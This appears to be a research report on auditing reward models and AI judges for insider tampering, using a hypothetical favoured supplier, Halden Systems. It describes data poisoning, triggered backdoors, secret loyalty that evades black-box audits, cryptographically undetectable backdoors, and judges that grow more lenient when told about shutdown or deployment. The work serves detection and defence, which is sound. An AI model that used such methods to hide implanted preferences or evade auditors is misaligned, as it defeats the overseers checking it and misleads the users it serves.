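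An auditor could measure behaviour directly by training a policy with each reward model and comparing what the two policies write. Gleave and colleagues warn that this is expensive, that a difference may come from the training instead of the reward, and that two policies can behave alike in the situations tested even though their rewards differ elsewhere. If a family has already stood out against clean retrains, the auditor at least knows which questions to ask the two policies.

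## Adapting the audit to AI judges

A reward model gives an answer nearly the same score every time, but an AI judge's verdict can vary between runs. Its preferences can also change without any change to its weights. The auditor therefore needs extra runs to measure how much verdicts vary when the setup stays the same and to find out which part of the setup has changed.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

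An insider who wants a judge to favour Halden Systems could add a sentence about the value of continuity to the rubric, delete a line about commercial neutrality from the constitution, or make the scoring code call a different version of the model. The insider could also raise the temperature, which makes close verdicts more random and so weakens whatever preference the judge had. An auditor who has the declared prompt can compare it with the prompt in use and spot an edit, but she can't tell from the comparison how the edit affects the verdicts.

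An overall score can hide large effects of an edit. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge fixed pairs of answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, and changed only the judge's instructions. Telling it to put accuracy first moved the overall score of one of the two competing models by half a point out of 100, yet the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 26.9% of the prompts. Most of those changes would have happened anyway, because repeating a setup changed the outcome on about 20% of the prompts, so the new instructions accounted for roughly 7 percentage points. Another version, which asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, changed 41.6% of the outcomes, mostly by turning wins and losses into ties.

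Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that natural-looking edits to a judge's rubric can preserve its agreement with reference labels on a benchmark while reducing its accuracy on other material by up to 27.9%. They also found that policies trained on the judge's verdicts pick up the shift. Benchmark scores are therefore no better a safeguard for judges than for reward models.

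The auditor also cannot assume that a judge follows its rubric. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a rubric item and one meant to violate it. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed each answer separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest. Larger judges probably follow a rubric more closely, but the auditor still has to test the prompt and the model together.

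### The procedure

The auditor makes four changes to the scoring step:

1. She shows the judge every pair in both orders, using a new session each time.
2. She repeats each order several times at the declared temperature. She alternates between the declared setup and the one in use, so that if a hosting company changes something halfway through, the change affects both.
3. She records the verdict and, in separate calls, asks for a score for each answer on its own.
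4. She runs the declared and current prompts with the declared and current models, in all four combinations.

Averaging a judge's scores over both orders of the answers removes a constant preference for one position. Yorke's scale runs from −2 (strongly prefers answer b) to +2 (strongly prefers answer a), with 0 for a tie. A judge that always slightly prefers whichever answer comes first gives +1 when a is first and −1 when b is first, which average to 0. An auditor who used only the order with a first would record +1 and mistake it for a preference about the content.

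The separate scores are useful because verdicts can exaggerate small differences. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI judges 29 questions, each with two good answers, and asked for 50 verdicts per question and 50 scores per answer. The judges regularly chose a winner, although the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. However, both sets of answers averaged above 9, which leaves little room for a favoured answer to score higher. The auditor should base her conclusion on whichever output training uses, verdicts or scores, and treat the other as supporting evidence.

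Comparing the four combinations shows where a change comes from. The table gives three invented cases. Each figure is the share of repeats in which the judge picks the answer that favours Halden.

| Source of the change | Declared model, declared prompt | Declared model, current prompt | Current model, declared prompt | Current model, current prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 60% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
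| Model | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Prompt and model together | 60% | 60% | 60% | 75% |

In the bottom row, the current model looks harmless with the declared prompt, as does the current prompt with the declared model, so an auditor who ran only these two tests would have cleared both. This could happen if someone had trained the model to respond to a phrase that appears only in the current prompt.

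All four runs are possible only if the declared model still exists. Hosting companies retire old versions, so a developer that rents its judge may be unable to supply the baseline a year later. An openly available model whose weights the developer can store is much easier to audit.

### How many repeats the auditor needs

A shift from 60% to 75% doesn't change the majority verdict, so it isn't a flip, but it can still matter in training. If a reward model learned perfectly from the judge's verdicts, the Bradley–Terry formula would give it a margin of log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 before the shift and log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 after it. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the increase of 0.69 would quadruple the policy's odds of writing the favoured answer.

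Few repeats can't show such a shift. With 10 from each setup, the difference between the two observed shares has a standard error of

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)/10] = 0.21

which is larger than the 0.15 the auditor is looking for. The usual formula for the number of repeats per setup is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.75,

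n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875)/0.0225 = 149

So she needs about 150 verdicts from each setup, or 75 in each order. On average the judge would pick the favoured answer 90 times before the change and about 112 times after it.

This is far more than she needs to find out which answer usually wins. In Yagubyan's study, an average of 11 repeats was enough for their majority to match that of all 50 with 95% probability. But she can't tell much about the strength of a preference from a stable majority.

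For a set of 2,000 pairs and four combinations, 150 repeats would mean 1.2 million verdicts. The auditor needs far fewer if she tests families of pairs instead of single pairs. A family of 40 pairs needs only four repeats of each to reach 160 verdicts, provided that the pairs shift in the same direction by about the same amount. Correcting for 50 families raises z₁ to 3.29 and n to about 324, or roughly eight repeats per pair, for a total of 64,000 verdicts. However, averaging over a family would hide a change that affects only one of its pairs.

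Judges are easier to test than reward models in one respect. If the developer claims that neither the prompt nor the model has changed, the auditor doesn't need clean retrains, because she can measure the noise by repeating the declared setup. Each call is a fresh draw from the same model, so the pairs in a family shouldn't drift together. This advantage disappears once the developer has authorised a move to a new model. The auditor usually can't retrain a commercial judge, so she has no sample of clean successors to compare the new one with.

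Repeats also reveal less at a temperature near zero. A judge that writes only a verdict will then give its more likely verdict almost every time, so preferences of 60% and 75% will both look like 100%. An extra run at a temperature of 1 shows the difference, but the auditor should report it separately because training doesn't use that setting. Some interfaces return the probability of each verdict. If the judge doesn't reason first, one such call in each order can replace the repeats.

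### How much current judges vary

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of the noise. Yorke repeated each setup on the same day, with a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers, also at temperature zero. For 16 judges, they measured how often the verdict changed when the answers were swapped, on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) made a similar measurement on 1,120 pairs with three small models.

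| Study | Judge | What differed between runs | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, reasoning first | Nothing | 17.7% to 21.2% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, verdict only | Nothing | 2.0% to 7.0% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge model | 38.3% |
| Norman and colleagues | 16 judges on MT-Bench | Order of answers | 9% (median) |
| Norman and colleagues | 16 judges on JudgeBench | Order of answers | 17% (median) |
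| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Three small models | Order of answers | 25.3% to 76.2% |

These rates aren't strictly comparable. Yorke counted a move from a win to a tie as a change and had already averaged the two orders, while the other studies looked at single verdicts. The judges are also a little old. The newest in Norman and colleagues' study came out in March 2026, and later models may be steadier.

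Still, a rate near 21% would make the simple flip count unreliable. In the earlier example, clean retrains of a reward model flipped 6% of the pairs, so a family with 12 flips out of 40 stood out. At 21.2%, an unaltered judge would change 8.5 verdicts per family on average, and about one family in eight would reach 12 by chance. With 50 families, about six would look at least as suspicious as Halden's. This is the main reason to average over repeats before comparing setups.

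The noise is concentrated in close cases. When Yorke repeated the default setup, outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts that an independent run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the largest margins. Near-ties, which are the most sensitive probes for a reward model, therefore need the most repeats with a judge, while anchor pairs need few.

Asking for the verdict alone makes a judge much more repeatable, but in Yorke's experiment these verdicts often differed from the ones given after reasoning. An auditor therefore shouldn't run all her probes this way if the developer's judge reasons first.

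A repeatable judge can also be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in Norman and colleagues' study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, with one of the two positions winning about 69% of the time. At the other extreme, Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away. Differences this large make position bias a useful clue that a model has changed. If a judge that used to treat both positions equally starts to favour one, someone may have replaced it with a smaller version.

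A judge may also prefer its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found this bias even with rubric items that a program can check, such as "no commas". On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. The bias was worst when judges compared two answers directly, which is the format of a probe pair. Taking a majority vote among judges from several developers reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

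Researchers disagree about how much of this is real favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge's own wrong answers tend to be on questions it finds hard, where its verdicts are unreliable anyway. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. When they repeated four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Their judges were mostly older than those Pombal and colleagues tested, so newer models may behave differently.

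The probe set already requires that the same writer produce both answers in a pair, which leaves a judge little room to favor its own writing. The auditor should also remove any sign of who wrote an answer. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that attribute an answer to the judge or to another model can themselves bias the verdict.

### A judge with altered weights

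Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BADJUDGE*, studied what happens when someone tampers with a judge, which nobody had done to the judges above. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rate answers from 1 to 5, and altered 10% of its training data so that it would reward a trigger that one favoured model always included in its answers. They then had the judge rate that model's answers to 80 questions.

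In the strongest setting, where the attacker controlled all of the training data, the favoured model's average rating rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Altering only 1% of the data still raised it from about 1.4 to 4.6. In the weakest setting, where the attacker had the least control, the rating rose by about one point with one type of trigger and didn't rise with the other two.

An auditor who checked only the judge's accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. On ordinary answers to 80 questions, its ratings exactly matched those of another judge, GPT-4o-mini, 34 times (42.5%) before the alteration and 36 times (45.0%) afterwards. Such a small and noisy test would also have missed a moderate decline. A safety classifier gives firmer evidence. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 92.7% both before and after tampering, but it passed 83% of unsafe inputs containing the trigger, up from 45%.

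The alteration was sometimes easier to detect. A version of the judge that compared two answers chose the favoured model's answer 95% of the time, up from 22.5%, but its agreement on ordinary pairs fell from 78.75% to 53.8%, a drop of 25 percentage points that any routine accuracy test should catch. Some of the less conspicuous triggers also lowered the rating judge's agreement by up to 19 points.

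Tong and colleagues didn't try a probe audit, but their results suggest an easy addition to one. The tampered judge gave the favoured model's answers an average of 4.9, while GPT-4o-mini gave them 1.6. If an auditor had asked a second judge to rate real answers from each model that stood to gain, they would have seen a gap of more than three points without knowing the trigger, because the answers already contained it. This works only when the favoured model's own answers contain the trigger, so it wouldn't help if the trigger were a phrase in users' questions.

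Of the repairs the researchers also tested, model merging, which averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting point, worked best. Merging the rating judge with the comparing judge lowered the favoured model's rating from 4.9 to 1.6 and raised agreement on ordinary answers to 53.8%, even though both judges had been through tampered training. Further training on clean data lowered the rating only to 2.8, and showing the judge examples of good evaluations hardly helped. A developer could therefore merge first and investigate later, but it should keep an unmerged copy of the tampered judge because merging destroys the evidence. Merging also requires access to the weights and doesn't fix a biased prompt.

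### Whether a judge might recognise a probe

A capable judge could respond to signs that an input is a test by giving different verdicts from those it gives in training. If its test verdicts matched the declared preferences, the audit would pass a biased judge.

There is little direct evidence about judges. The closest experiment is in *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which had three openly available judges label 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe. Three of the four conditions added a short note to the judges' standing instructions about what would happen to the model that wrote the answers, such as retraining or permanent shutdown. The largest effect was on subtly harmful answers. One judge, a version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled 33.1% of them unsafe without a note and 23.3% when the note said that high scores would lead to wide deployment.

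The judges became more lenient in most comparisons, but on one of the safety benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B labelled slightly more of the subtly harmful answers unsafe when a note mentioned shutdown or deployment. Gupta and colleagues collected only one judgment per answer and condition, so some of the smaller shifts could be due to chance. More importantly, the notes told the judges that an evaluation was under way and what depended on it. The experiment therefore shows that judges can react to such information, but it does not show that they would infer it from a probe.

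It does show that reading a judge's reasoning is a poor way to check. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences in any of the 4,560 judgments made with a note. A more careful reader might not do much better. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a language model to label reasoning in which a model inferred that the user wanted to evaluate it or recognised a test question. These labels agreed with a person's in 47 of 50 cases. But when the labelling model can't see the task, it can mistake ordinary reasoning about assessing an answer for awareness of being tested. Nearly all of an AI judge's reasoning is about assessing answers, so anyone who labels it also needs to see the full prompt.

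The better defence is to make the probes look like training inputs. The auditor can match the wording and length of her prompts to the training logs, use answers in the policy's current style, and send the probes through the same template in batches mixed with real pairs. Matched pairs whose answers are identical except for "Halden" and "Marlow" don't look like anything a policy would produce. She can instead use the variant with a separate pair for each supplier, and give each pair two naturally different answers. This makes each input look more ordinary but requires more repeats, because she has to estimate the difference between two noisy preferences.

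Rescoring the training logs can also show whether the judge behaves differently during the audit. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 logged pairs alongside the probes. If repeating the declared setup normally changes 20% of verdicts, the figure for this sample should fall between about 17.5% and 22.5%, allowing for chance. A result of 30% would mean that something about the audit, perhaps only a formatting error, is affecting the judge. A normal result suggests that the audit setting isn't affecting the judge, but the subject of the probes could still stand out. If the policy almost never writes about hospital suppliers, a question about Halden will be unusual even when the auditor has copied the format carefully.

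## Whether the probes can catch a narrow change

All the tests described so far need at least some probes that involve the altered preference. If an insider changes how a reward model treats one company or phrase, nearly all its other margins may stay unchanged. Catching the change then depends more on how well the auditor guesses its subject than on her statistics.

### Probes drawn at random

An auditor with no particular suspicion could draw probes at random from a large pool of prompts, such as the training logs. If the change affects a fraction f of the pool, n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, as when she samples log entries for rescoring. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

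n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small. With this many probes, the auditor has a 95% chance of at least one hit.

One hit is enough when she rescores training logs, because the declared model should reproduce every logged score. She needs more than that to compare a baseline with an authorised update, because retraining flips some pairs anyway. Clean retrains flipped 6% of pairs in the earlier example, so 300 probes would produce about 18 ordinary flips, and she couldn't tell the one that matters from the rest. 3/f is therefore a lower bound on the number of probes she needs.

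The auditor can notice the change from the overall flip rate only if it adds enough flips to stand out from ordinary variation. The last column of the table shows how many probes she needs for an 80% chance of noticing it, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The calculation assumes that the change flips every pair it affects, that ordinary flips are independent, and that she knows the 6% rate exactly, so real audits would need more probes.

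| Share of prompts affected | Probes for one likely hit (3/f) | Probes to detect a higher flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 55 |
| 1% | 300 | 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 39 million |

For narrow changes, each tenfold drop in f multiplies the number of probes needed (last column) by about 100. Extra flips grow in proportion to the number of probes, while ordinary variation grows only with its square root, so the auditor can detect any change with enough probes. A narrow change, however, may require more probes than anyone could score.

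A good guess greatly reduces these numbers. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 training prompts concerns Halden Systems, that the user mentions an outage in 1 in 20 of those, and that the altered reward model favours the company only in those cases.

| What the auditor guesses | Share of her probes affected | Probes for one likely hit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| The company | 1 in 20 | 60 |
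| The company and the outage | All | 1 |

She still needs more than one hit, but every further pair about Halden's outages adds to the evidence in the bottom row, unlike in the top row, where almost none of her further probes do.

### A preference for a named entity

*Best-of-Venom* tested whether adding preference pairs to a reward model's training data could make it prefer answers that praised a chosen entity or, in separate runs, criticised it. The six entities included Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The added pairs came to between 1% and 5% of the original data. The entity test compared an answer that mentioned the entity in the intended tone with the answer that people had originally preferred.

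| Training data | Test | Clean model | Altered models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, conversations with an AI assistant | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Chose the answer about the entity | 22.2% | 87.8% |
| SHP, questions and answers from Reddit | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| SHP | Chose the answer about the entity | 64.7% | 89.8% |

Accuracy on the roughly 2,300 ordinary pairs in the HH-RLHF test set showed no sign of tampering, and thousands more pairs on cookery or algebra would presumably have shown none either. Suppose instead that an auditor wrote ten independent pairs about the right entity and raised an alarm if the model chose the entity's answer at least six times. A clean model that chooses the entity's answer 22.2% of the time would set off the alarm in about 1% of audits, and an altered model with a rate of 87.8% would set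 it off in 99.6%.

If she had to screen 50 names at once, she would need to allow for the repeated testing. With 20 pairs per name and an alarm at 12, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 unaltered names would be about 1.5%, and she would still almost certainly catch the altered one. These calculations treat the pairs as independent and use averages over the entities. Results for pairs about the same company are usually correlated, so a real family should be larger.

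*Best-of-Venom* reports accuracy but not flips, so a full comparison of margins might still have shown small shifts on unrelated subjects. The auditor probably could not have worked out from those shifts whom the change favoured.

The Reddit results show why an auditor needs a baseline as well as the right name. The clean model chose the entity's answer 64.7% of the time, perhaps because a language model had written those answers and they read better than the average Reddit post. An auditor who expected an even split might have accused an innocent developer. If she knows the clean rate, about 17 independent pairs give her an 80% chance of telling the clean model's 64.7% from the altered model's 89.8%.

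These tests used ordinary prompts, and the entity appeared in the answers. A probe for this kind of preference therefore needs an answer that mentions Pfizer, but the question can be about almost anything. An auditor who asked only direct questions about Pfizer would be testing a somewhat different preference.

The researchers also used the altered reward models to train policies over three rounds, keeping the highest-scoring of 32 answers each time. In 18 of 24 cases, the policy increasingly gave the intended kind of answer, and did so on at least 10% of test prompts by the end. In all but one of these cases, the reward model chose the intended kind of answer at least 82.8% of the time, and a preference that strong is easy to find with probes about the right entity. The exception was a 71.4% preference for criticism of Coca-Cola, and the researchers think longer training might pass other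 weak preferences on to the policy.

Their policies had also learned directly from some of the added answers, so the experiment overstates the effect of an altered reward model alone. The researchers estimate that such a model would probably succeed only if the policy already mentioned the entity in more than about 5% of its answers, since reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy writes. An altered reward model therefore probably couldn't make a policy praise Halden when asked about recipes, but it could still affect the answers the hospital manager gets, because answers to a question about Halden already mention the company.

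### A preference that depends on a trigger

A trigger makes the auditor's task much harder. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* tested reward models that were supposed to prefer the safer of two answers but had learned to prefer the harmful one whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. The table gives the results for models with 7 billion parameters.

| Preference data altered | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy with the trigger |
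|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A model with 13 billion parameters behaved much the same, with 45.1% accuracy on pairs containing the trigger word when 0.5% of the data was altered. Each test used about 2,200 pairs, and without the word, even the full set showed no loss of accuracy. An auditor would have to know the word to test for it, but about 14 pairs containing it would then give her an 80% chance of noticing the fall from 73.3% to 42.5%. She could do better still by scoring each pair with and without the word, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* treats a single reversal as confirmation.

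The auditor can't list every possible trigger. The effect was similar for all seven triggers in the study, one of which was a single token long. If the trigger were a string of eight random lower-case letters, there would be 26⁸, or about 209 billion, candidates. Trying them at random would take more than 600 billion probes for a 95% chance of a hit. Ordinary questions would never contain the string, however many she wrote.

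The policy was harder to alter than the reward model. Altering 0.5% of the data was enough to change the reward model's preferences, but the policy picked up the harmful behaviour only at about 5%. The threshold fell to 3% when the researchers trained the policy for twice as long or restricted the change to one harmful topic. When they restricted the topic, the behaviour hardly spread to others. They say that altering 5% may be impractical for an attacker. That is reasonable for the outside annotator they had in mind, but an executive or engineer with access to the whole dataset could alter more.

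These two studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small and old by current standards. Later work has mostly confirmed that tampering is possible. According to *SAFER*, researchers had done much less to detect or correct the weakness than to demonstrate it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between learning a preference and acting on it. After training on data in which 10% of the preference pairs were altered, two models preferred the implanted answer on nearly all of the altered pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to what they wrote for new prompts. This experiment trained the models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

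In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models of several sizes produced the implanted behaviour on 0.0% of ordinary prompts after every stage of post-training. These models were also policies rather than reward models, but the result gives an auditor no reason to expect a triggered reward model to show its altered preferences without the trigger.

### What auditors found when they questioned policies

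A preference for one principal that appears only in certain circumstances falls between a plain preference and an arbitrary trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the condition for loyalty to one politician was that the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. In new conversations that met this condition, three sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5 encouraged extreme actions on the politician's behalf about 70% of the time. They did so at most 2.5% of the time when the user's views weren't extreme, and at most 1% of the time when the user supported a different politician.

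The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty without looking inside the models. They used five techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the first words of its reply, and varied how much the auditor knew. Each figure in the table comes from 150 attempts per model, and a person checked every apparent success.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
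| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 3.3% to 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% to 16.7% |

Knowing which politician the model favoured helped auditors more than knowing when it did so, but most attempts failed even with both pieces of information. Three further models were trained on data in which at most 12.5% of examples showed the loyalty. These models still showed it in 55.5% to 64.5% of conversations that met the condition, but an auditor who knew only the politician succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts.

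The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model. When Petri had full information, people who read the transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. They also saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before its loyalty training. A weak model may go along with an extreme user whoever the politician is, so the raw rate is weak evidence of loyalty.

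To address this problem, the researchers repeated the five techniques on the 7-billion-parameter model, using four other politicians as matched controls. The success rate was 18% for the real principal and between 4% and 8% for the controls. With 50 attempts per politician, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is suggestive rather than conclusive. When the auditor knew only who the politician was, Petri found no clear difference between the real principal and the controls.

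All of these results concern policies, not reward models. An auditor has to get a policy to write something disloyal, but with a reward model she can write the disloyal answer herself and measure the margin between its score and that of a neutral answer. This should help most in the third row of the table, where she knows the condition. She could write prompts that meet it, try many politicians' names in the answers and see which name raises the score. It wouldn't help her find an unknown condition, because a reward model's margin can look normal until the prompt meets that condition. No one appears to have repeated the experiment on a reward model, so the low detection rates shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how a probe audit would perform.

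Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, 100 random training conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each one was.

| Loyal examples in the dataset | Conversations with the highest rating | Of those, loyal examples |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
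| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are tiny. A random sample from the first dataset would contain about 12 loyal examples, so the monitor probably gave more than half of them a lower rating. But one correct flag may be enough to start an investigation. The examples were unusually easy to recognise because they encouraged violence and other extreme acts, whereas reversed labels on two sensible answers about a software contract would look like a difference of opinion. *Best-of-Venom* considers this kind of filtering ineffective against its own altered pairs, which closely resembled the ordinary answers.

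Training data can give a model a preference that inspecting the data does not reveal. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* describes an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which models came to favour the United Kingdom after training on data from which the researchers had removed every explicit reference to it. Even a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked could not filter it out. But the preference was easy to see in the models' answers, because they named the UK when asked for their favourite country. In a case like this, a probe about the right country would catch a preference that inspecting the data had missed.

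### A list of possible principals

These results suggest that auditors should test separately for changes tied to a guessable entity and changes tied to an arbitrary trigger. For entities, the auditor can work from a list. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests including governments, large companies, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI developers, and testing most thoroughly for the principals who could do the most harm. For a reward model, the list should also include the people who can alter it, their employers and investors, and their main rivals, since an insider may prefer to damage a competitor.

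Suppose the auditor writes 20 pairs with a gap for a name and fills the gap with each of 200 names, making 4,000 pairs. She scores them with both models and calculates the mean shift for each name. Most names should show a small shift. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the largest gain among 200 unaltered names will typically be nearly three standard deviations above the average, so a gain of that size isn't suspicious, but a gain of six standard deviations would be.

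Comparing names in this way also gives her a rough measure of ordinary variation if she has few clean retrains. The comparison assumes that the names are alike, which isn't true of a list containing both Norway and a hospital supplier. She should therefore give each principal several controls of the same kind, size and fame, such as Marlow and Orrin for Halden.

Adding conditions multiplies the work, so 200 principals and 50 conditions make 10,000 combinations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* considers a search of this kind prohibitively expensive for policies, because each combination might take 20 automated conversations and a judge to assess them. A reward model takes far less computation to test. Twenty pairs per combination would mean 400,000 answers, and at the speed Malik and colleagues reported for RewardBench 2, a typical model with 8 billion parameters could score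 them in under eight hours. Thinking of the right 50 conditions is harder, and after correcting for 10,000 families, only a large shift will stand out.

The list may not need to contain the exact principal. One version of the loyal Qwen model, whose loyalty was less sharply defined, also favoured other politicians, particularly those who resembled the principal. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another. The main models showed almost no such spillover, so an auditor can't rely on it.

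A list of names has other gaps. It won't include an obscure company that an engineer's relative founded last year. Probes built from the list also won't reveal a preference that helps a principal without naming it, such as one for a technical requirement that only Halden's software meets. To find that preference, the auditor would need advice from someone who knows the hospital software business. And if a loyal model shows its preference only when given a password, the list is of little use even when it contains the right name, because none of the probes will include the password.

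### Undetectable backdoors

Cryptography sets a firmer limit on what probes can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that someone who controls a model can give it a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. They worked with classifiers, such as a bank's model for approving or refusing loans. The result matters for reward models too, because a reward model that chooses between two answers can be treated as a classifier.

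Their more general proof uses digital signatures, which are strings of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input carries a valid signature, in which case it gives the output the attacker wants. The proof shows that, without the key, even a tester who can put any question to both models has no efficient way to find a single input on which their outputs differ.

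This is the same comparison that a probe audit makes, with the original as the baseline. Keeping the probes secret doesn't help, and neither does writing a million of them. The result rests on three assumptions:

- The signature scheme is secure, as much of modern computer security already assumes.
- The tester has limited computing power and sees only inputs and outputs.
- The attacker can modify the model itself, and doesn't have to work through its training data.

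Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, random-feature models and neural networks with one hidden layer. The attacker uses the official training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. If certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, are as hard as experts believe, even a tester with the finished weights and all the training data can't detect the tampering. The proof doesn't apply to modern reward models, which have many layers and are trained differently, but it does show that access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor.

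How the insider made the change matters a great deal. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor can't have this kind of protection if the attacker installs it only through the labels of training examples. The result explicitly covers altered preference pairs. If training on labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises it equally well. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule too hard to learn this way, because the attacker's own training would then fail to install it.

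Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. The attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. The two sides were also nearly equally accurate on three earlier types of backdoor, based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice.

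The theorem helps the auditor only after she has found a few suspicious flips. If she can collect enough similar ones, then by the theorem she can work out a full account of the trigger. The defender in the proof has the model's weights and many inputs labeled by whether they contain the trigger, and Kaneko says such inputs may be hard to obtain. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests methods of recovering an unknown trigger from a model's weights, but these belong to the investigation that follows a probe audit.

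Kaneko's result does not cover an insider who edits the weights or controls the random numbers. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Against such an insider, the auditor has to rely on hashes, independent retraining and replays of the training run. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party checking the training should supply the random numbers or have several parties generate them together. In an independent retrain, the auditor can do this by choosing the seeds. The retrained model then replaces the suspect one, so the auditor doesn't need to prove the suspect model clean.

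Their other suggestions are less dependable. A developer could train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but they show that a backdoor based on signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker has to alter an input. An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

### Why a broad effect is harder to hide

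The proofs assume an attacker who can benefit from very rare inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must make up a vanishingly small share of ordinary data. Someone who wants one fraudulent loan can still use the backdoor by submitting the right application. But an insider who alters a reward model usually wants the resulting policy to behave differently for many users who know nothing about a trigger.

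If the trigger never occurs in training, the altered scores never affect the policy. To change the policy's behaviour broadly, the insider has to affect many training answers, which raises f. In the 2023 backdoor study, altering about 5% of the data changed the policy, and the researchers used the same prompts to train the reward model and the policy. An auditor who drew 60 of those prompts at random would therefore have had a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, even if she would never have thought of it when writing her own questions.

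Auditors have good reason to take some probes verbatim from the training logs. An insider who controls the training prompts could make a trigger common in training but absent from everything an auditor would think to write. An auditor using only hand-written probes would then estimate that f is close to zero, even though the policy was regularly encountering the altered preference during training.

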